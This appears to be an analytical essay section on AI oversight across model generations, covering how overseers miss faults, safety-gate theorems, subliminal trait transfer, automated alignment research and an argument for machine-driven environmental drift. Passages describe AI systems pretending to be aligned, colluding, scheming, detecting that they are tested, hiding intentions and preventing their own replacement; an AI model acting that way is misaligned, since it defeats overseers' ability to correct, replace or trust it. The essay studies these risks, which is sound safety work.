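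The table gives their assessment of six techniques and omits the seventh, iterated amplification, which they rate inconsistently. In training with human feedback, people rate a model's answers. In training with AI feedback, another model rates them using written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker supervisor. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a network that are associated with traits such as honesty, and alters them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

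| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay much extra for safety | copes | copes | copes | unclear | copes | at risk |
| Capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | copes | unclear |
| The system pretends to be aligned from early in training | at risk | at risk | at risk | copes | at risk | copes |
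| AI systems collude | copes | at risk | at risk | at risk | copes | unclear |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | copes | copes |
| Judging work is nearly as hard as doing it | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | copes | copes |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | at risk | copes |

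The three techniques that are cheapest to add to current training (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) have almost the same weaknesses, so combining them adds little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Together they address nearly every problem in the table except good behaviour that fails to generalise. It is unclear whether developers will pay for debate. Scientist AI has the fewest weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to use it.

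Dung and Mai call these ratings exploratory. They are reasoned judgements, and nobody has measured the failure rates behind them. "At risk" can mean anything from a small chance of failure to near certainty. The table is more useful for choosing which techniques to combine than for estimating how safe a combination would be.

### What the experiments imply for the size claim

These experiments count against the size claim if it means that capable overseers will inevitably keep missing most errors. Adding a single word removed most of the blind spot that Tsui measured, and a change of procedure cut the share of wrong answers that Zhou's judge accepted from 72% to about 1%. Engels and colleagues found that greater ability helped overseers more than adversaries in three of their four games.

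The experiments are also evidence that greater capability alone will not remove blind spots. KataGo played far above human level but still lost to a poor player. In the experiments by Tsui and Zhou, models did not use knowledge they had until a researcher changed the training or the instructions.

The risk from an overseer's blind spot depends heavily on how many attempts are made to get past it. Suppose an overseer wrongly approves 0.1% of faulty successors, and a developer keeps submitting new versions that are all faulty. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one faulty version passes is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. An overseer with a tenth of that error rate allows about ten times as many attempts for the same risk. But more capable AI also makes attempts easier to make, and attempts informed by earlier rejections succeed sooner than random ones.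 Greater capability therefore makes the process safer only if overseers improve faster than the search for their mistakes does.

None of these studies tested an AI overseer judging a successor that does research better than it can. They used arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and Go because researchers need to know the right answer to count how often an overseer gets it wrong. A fault that every available check misses won't appear in any measured error rate. Developers can reduce this problem by comparing a system's predictions with what later happens, which doesn't require an overseer to know the answer in advance, but that may be too late to prevent harm from a dangerous fault.

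## Do missed failures build up over generations, and does that make catastrophe likely?

An overseer that misses one dangerous fault in a hundred may seem reliable when it judges a single successor, but it must judge every generation, and one severe enough mistake could be irreversible. The total risk depends on how many generations there are and how fast the overseer's error rate falls.

### Adding up the risk

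Let *e*ₙ be the probability that generation *n* admits a fatal fault. If the generations are independent, the chance that none of them ever does is

(1 − *e*₁) × (1 − *e*₂) × (1 − *e*₃) × …

If each *e*ₙ is below 1, this product stays above zero when the sum *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ + … is finite and falls to zero otherwise. This is because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and for small *e* the logarithm of 1 − *e* is almost exactly −*e*.

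The table gives the chance of no fatal fault for three overseers that all start with a 1% error rate.

| Error rate in generation *n* | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1% divided by *n* | 97% | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| 1%, then half as much each time | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The second overseer is certain to fail eventually, but its chance of not having failed stays above one half for nearly 10^30 generations. At one generation a second, that is more than a trillion times the age of the universe. Proving that an overseer will eventually fail therefore doesn't show that it is likely to fail in any period people care about.

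A chance above zero isn't much comfort either, since it could be one in a billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky set a stricter standard in 2006. He wrote that one way to prove safe self-improvement impossible would be to show that no AI can rewrite itself many times with knowable stability and a "bounded low cumulative failure probability". If "low" means at most 10%, the first overseer in the table can judge 10 generations, the second about 21,000, and the third any number.

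The number of generations is also partly a choice. Some people expect a wise superintelligence to be patient, because it would gain almost nothing by building a smarter successor a thousand years sooner in a universe that may last a trillion years. Companies racing each other have much less reason to wait.

### Can a gate stay safe and keep accepting improvements?

An overseer can keep its total risk at zero by rejecting everything. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether it can do so while the system goes on improving. In this preprint, as in Moser and colleagues' model, a gate judges each change that a system proposes to itself. At step *n*, the gate accepts an unsafe change with probability δₙ and a safe one with probability TPRₙ, short for "true positive rate". Scrivens sets two conditions:

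- The sum of the δₙ is finite, which bounds the risk.
- The sum of the TPRₙ is infinite, so that the system never stops accepting improvements.

The first condition is stricter than necessary. If a tenth of the proposed changes are unsafe, *e*ₙ is only a tenth of δₙ. A system that proposed fewer and fewer unsafe changes could keep its total risk finite even if δₙ never fell.

Scrivens argues that a gate that works as a classifier can't in practice meet both conditions. A classifier measures some features of a change and uses them to predict whether the change is safe. Suppose the gate gives each change a score and accepts those above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width, with safe changes scoring one standard deviation higher on average. If the threshold lets through 1% of unsafe changes, it lets through about 9% of safe ones.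 If it lets through one unsafe change in 10,000, it lets through 0.33% of safe ones, and if it lets through one in a million, that falls to 0.009%.

The general result is the inequality

TPRₙ ≤ *C* × δₙ^β,

where *C* and β depend on how much the two groups overlap and β is less than 1. With the bell curves above, β can be 2/3. If δₙ falls as 1/*n*², then TPRₙ falls at least as fast as a multiple of 1/*n*^(4/3), which has a finite sum. The gate has met the first condition and failed the second, so the system almost surely stops improving at some point. Scrivens proves this for any δₙ that falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p*, with *p* above 1, under mild conditions on the overlap. Combining several classifiers doesn't help, because a panel that accepts or rejects is also a classifier.

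Scrivens acknowledges that if δₙ falls more slowly, for example as 1/(*n* (ln *n*)²), its sum is still finite and a classifier can in principle meet both conditions. But such a classifier would improve the system very slowly. With the same bell curves, a million steps and δₙ adding up to 1, the acceptance rates for safe changes add up to at most about 87, compared with 500,000 for a classifier that accepted half of all safe changes.

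Scrivens's solution is a gate that proves each change safe. It starts from parameters already verified as safe with some margin. For example, suppose a drone stays at least 2 metres from every obstacle in a set of test scenarios, and changing its parameters by one unit moves its route by at most 4 metres. Any change of less than half a unit then keeps the drone clear of the obstacles in those scenarios. A gate that accepts only such changes has δₙ = 0 at every step and still accepts a steady share of the safe changes.

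This gate meets the second condition in a rather weak sense, because the condition is only about how many changes are accepted, not how much each one achieves. Every version the gate accepts stays close to the starting point, and going further requires someone to verify a new starting point. For a network shaped like a seven-billion-parameter language model, Scrivens calculated a safe distance of about two ordinary training steps.

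Scrivens also tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All 50 random changes within the safe distance passed, as did 92 of 100 beyond it. But "safe" meant only that the model hadn't become much worse at predicting text. The safe distance was also based on an estimate of the model's sensitivity, with a safety factor of five, rather than a proof.

The preprint concludes that safety gates should verify changes instead of classifying them, but its theorems don't quite support that distinction. A classifier could also use distance from a verified starting point as a feature. The drone's gate succeeds because no change within a certain distance of that point is unsafe. The impossibility theorem assumes that no such region exists, so any range of feature values containing safe changes also contains unsafe ones. It applies to any overseer whose features are imperfect in this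 way, whether it is called a verifier or a classifier.

The theorem therefore can't settle the size claim, because it limits how well an overseer can tell safe changes from unsafe ones, and a more capable overseer might be better at this. A classifier that accepts 1% of unsafe changes will accept 37% of safe ones if its bell curves for the two groups are two standard deviations apart, and 75% if they are three apart. Scrivens reports gaps below 0.1 in three physical control systems. This shows that simple features can separate the groups poorly, but not how well a capable overseer's features would do. The preprint also acknowledges that a classifier may do well enough over 100 steps or fewer, which could cover many generations of new models but not a system that rewrites itself every minute.

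### When one generation's mistakes affect the next

The calculations so far treat the generations as independent. The product formula still works without independence if *e*ₙ is the chance of a fatal fault in generation *n* given that no earlier generation had one. Dependence can make the total risk lower or higher.

For the same average failure rate, the risk over many generations is lower when developers are unsure how good their overseer is. Suppose the overseer either never lets a fatal fault through or does so in 2% of generations, and the two cases are equally likely. The average rate is 1%, but the chance of getting through 100 generations without a fatal fault is 57%, compared with 37% for an overseer known to fail 1% of the time. An overseer that has lasted many generations without letting a fatal fault through is probably the kind that never does.

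Inherited faults raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a sound overseer lets through a fatal fault in 0.1% of generations, which leaves a 90% chance of surviving 100 generations. If a lesser defect has a 1% chance of entering in each generation, passes to every later one, and raises the chance of a fatal fault to 5% per generation, the chance of surviving 100 generations falls to about 41%. If a separate audit also has a 50% chance of removing the defect in each generation, the chance of survival rises to about 83%. A system can therefore tolerate a steady supply of small defects much better if something removes them quickly than if each generation copies them from the last.

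Some inherited traits are very hard to see. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on the lists. That copy became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. A similar experiment passed on a tendency to give harmful answers.

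An overseer who read every line of that training data would have found nothing wrong. However, the transfer generally failed when the two models came from different starting networks. Developers who keep retraining the same network are therefore more exposed to this problem than those who train each successor from a new one, although starting over is expensive and prevents only this kind of transfer.

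*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), describes how mistakes could also be passed on through research. In the paper's model, human researchers and one AI agent estimate the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor. The paper argues that this process could go wrong even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming.

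One reason is that correct studies can add up to a wrong assessment. Suppose a company initially puts the chance that the next agent is scheming at 50%. It then receives ten reassuring studies, each with a result twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then about 5%.

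Bowkis and colleagues expect people to find such errors harder to catch in AI research than in human research. As in Zhou's experiment, training for approval would leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that few people would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Once agents invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure spreads to all the research that relies on it.

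Their paper doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Its main point is that most sciences eventually correct their mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that a medium called the aether carried light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. In alignment, the release of a dangerous system may be what exposes the mistake. That is a good reason for caution about the first such release, but many errors will show up in weaker systems, where developers can recover from them.

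### Will a nearly corrigible system find its own faults?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a reason to expect the error rate to fall with each generation. A corrigible system lets people change it or shut it down. He argues that even a roughly corrigible system will try to help its developers find its remaining faults, including those in its corrigibility. Each round of repairs would then bring it closer to what they intended. Researchers call this a basin of attraction, because a ball released anywhere in a basin rolls towards the bottom.

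If the basin works, *e*ₙ falls by a constant factor each generation, as in the last row of the table, and the total risk stays small forever.

Critics call the picture misleading because developers can repair only the faults they can detect. Suppose the error rate starts at 1%, with 0.9% from detectable faults and 0.1% from undetectable ones. If the detectable part halves each generation and the rest stays the same, the total will at first seem to be falling towards zero. But the chance of getting through 100 generations is 89%, and the chance of getting through 1,000 is only 36%.

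Developers of self-improving AI have been compared to shipbuilders who must deliver the first ocean-going cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. The builders soon fix every leak they find, but whether the ship survives a storm after ten years at sea depends on how well they understand waves, rust and salt. AI developers test a system while it has little power, has learned little since its training and hasn't yet redesigned itself. All of that changes as it takes over more research. The easiest repair in machine learning is to train against whatever bad behaviour appears, which may remove the behaviour but leave its cause. The system can help the developers, but it is also guessing about conditions it hasn't met.

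One objection is that the system could report the change while its commitments are only beginning to shift. Critics reply that people often change their minds quickly once they think a matter through. But some people lose their religious faith in stages over years, with plenty of warning. It is unknown whether an AI's commitments would change quickly or slowly, and a slow change helps only if the system would still report it.

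Another objection is that engineers can reproduce the ocean's effects in a test. They can soak a ship's joints in warm seawater to produce ten years' worth of corrosion in a month, then test their strength. This works because engineers know that bolts rust and roughly how fast. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's goals change as it learns and redesigns itself. The critics agree that if developers could reliably read a system's beliefs and desires, the work would be hard but manageable.

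Christiano's argument is convincing for faults that the system or its developers can recognise, but the critics are right that it guarantees nothing about the rest. The practical question is how many faults persist across generations, and neither side has measured that.

### The argument that machines will change the planet

So far, a fatal fault has been something that gets through by bad luck. Landry and Ellen argue that small uncorrected effects would all push in the same direction. Ellen calls this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material a system is made of. The argument runs as follows:

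1. A fully general AI would maintain itself. Its machines would mine, refine and manufacture replacements for its worn-out parts, without human help.
2. The parts would keep changing as the system produced new hardware and learned new code, and each variant would affect its surroundings a little differently.
3. Some variants would happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply. These would become more common, even if nothing intended it.
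4. The system as a whole would therefore create more and more of the conditions that its artificial parts need.
5. People need different conditions. Melting silicon takes more than 1,400 °C and chips run best in the cold, while the human body can stand neither.
6. The system could not track and correct most of these effects, so it could not stop the drift.
7. Conditions on Earth would eventually leave the range in which people can survive.

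Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. In this argument, an AI may have harmless goals and still lose to selection among its own parts, whereas in the better-known idea of instrumental convergence, an AI seeks resources because they serve almost any goal. Ellen compares the problem to the way the parasite *Toxoplasma* spreads. It makes infected rats lose their fear of cats, so cats eat them, even though rats are far more capable than the parasite.

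Ellen accepts that control is never complete and says the question is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. He argues that the system must also model its environment and simulate what will happen, which adds two steps to his loop of detecting, comparing and correcting. Losses compound across the five steps, so if each one handles 90% of what reaches it, the system controls only 59% of its effects.

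This is the right test, but he doesn't estimate either side of it. 59% could be far more than necessary if nearly all effects are harmless, or far too little if the other 41% includes something that slowly removes oxygen from the air. Ellen has said that Landry is working with Anders Sandberg, who studied survival through backup copies, on a mathematical model of how closely lethal and harmless outputs are mixed. Such a model could help supply the missing estimates if its assumptions match real systems.

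### Objections to the argument and Ellen's replies

Some critics doubt that there is a rigorous argument to assess. One complained that Landry uses words such as "proof" and "theorem" in unusual ways, and that following his reasoning seems to require a 517-page book of metaphysics. This critic expected the work with Sandberg to produce a result like the good regulator theorem or Rice's theorem, correct but only slightly relevant because its premises would be too strong.

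Ellen replied that he and Landry now say "formal reasoning" instead of "proof", and that philosophers and software engineers also reason formally without ordinary mathematical notation. He pointed out that Sandberg takes the work seriously, as does Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute who usually distrusts metaphysics. These endorsements are a reason to read the argument, but anyone who claims that human extinction is certain still has to provide the missing steps in a form that others can check.

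The same critic asked why failures should build up. A semiconductor factory has failures every day, but they don't accumulate until everyone in it is dead, because people and machines notice and fix them. Ellen answered that factories also depend on people. A factory that killed too many of its workers or suppliers would have to close, so the economy keeps factories reasonably safe even when nobody plans it. A fully self-sufficient AI would lose that restraint and would have to rely on deliberate control.

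Ellen is right that this restraint would disappear, but its loss doesn't show that the other safeguard will fail. The claim that both will fail depends on step 6 of the argument.

Selection also causes this drift only if variants pass on their differences and inspectors keep missing them. Suppose one part in a million of the system belongs to a variant that multiplies 5% faster per generation than the others. If inspectors remove 10% of that variant each generation, it dies out. If they can't recognise it, it makes up half of the system after about 280 generations. Ellen's concern about interpretability, that inspection leaves the undetected variants to grow, is reasonable for learned code but much weaker for hardware and programs copied exactly from a fixed original.

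The critic also compared the argument to one by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who thinks natural selection will favour selfish AI systems but proposes remedies, such as careful design of their motives and institutions that reward cooperation. If people or AI systems can arrange for harmless variants to do best, selection works in humanity's favour. Ellen replied that selection also acts on the parts of agents and the connections between those parts, which such remedies may not affect. That may be true, but the outcome is still uncertain, and the critic was right that the argument can't justify 99% confidence in extinction.

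Step 5 also has a gap, because different needs don't have to conflict. People already melt silicon in closed furnaces while the staff next door work at room temperature. Ellen accepts that a system could control temperature and pressure locally, but says that its parts would need countless other conditions. To close the gap, he would have to name some of these conditions that can't be kept inside a building, or show that a self-sufficient AI wouldn't keep them there.

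Ellen also makes a more modest claim, that nobody can guarantee the risk will stay below an acceptable level. He thinks this is reason enough never to build such a system. Someone who wants a guarantee before risking everyone's lives could agree with him and still think extinction is unlikely.

### From a missed fault to a catastrophe

Whether missed faults make catastrophe likely depends on how often they occur, how severe they are, and whether people notice and reverse their effects in time. Suppose overseers miss a fault in 20% of generations, 1% of those faults could cause a catastrophe, and people fail to stop 10% of those. The risk is then 0.02% per generation, or about 2% over 100 generations. If instead 10% of missed faults could cause a catastrophe and people fail to stop half of those, the risk is 1% per generation, or about 63% over 100. Nobody has measured any of these numbers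 for advanced AI, so the risk could be low or high.

Greater capability can make failures less severe or more severe. Some people expect a superintelligence to make almost no serious mistakes, because it could test its plans in detailed simulations first. Others reply that it would attempt much harder tasks, such as experiments with unfamiliar physics, where one mistake could kill everyone.

If inspection misses a fault, people may still notice its effects. A successor that makes bad investments will lose money, even if its code looks perfect. But *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives reasons to think people could be slow to notice. Lermen estimates that 10,000 automated AI researchers would write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, some 10,000 times what 1,000 people could read full-time. People would have to rely on summaries written by other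 AI systems, and they tend to stop checking a system that has been right many times. They could still notice a power cut or a failed product without reading everything, so the volume matters most for faults whose effects appear only in the research itself.

Today, developers who discover a serious fault can go back to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause. Lermen argues that these options may disappear if a strongly superhuman system is misaligned, because it could hide its intentions and prevent its own replacement. He doesn't show how likely this is, and the argument doesn't apply to every fault. Developers could still replace a system that had a blind spot in chemistry but didn't resist. The damage would then be permanent only if its physical effects couldn't be reversed, as with the release of a deadly virus.

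Going back to an earlier model also requires a copy from before the fault entered. If that was ten generations ago and the company has kept only the last three versions, every copy may contain the fault. Developers can avoid this by keeping old versions, which is cheap, but they would still have to find out when the fault entered and be able to do without everything the later versions were running.

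Landry and Ellen's argument also depends on this last condition. If the environment changed over centuries, people would have a long time to measure the change, and it would kill them only if they and any AI systems on their side could no longer do anything about it. So people would have to lose control of industry long before the environment became deadly, and the selection of machine parts doesn't explain why they would hand over control or be unable to take it back.
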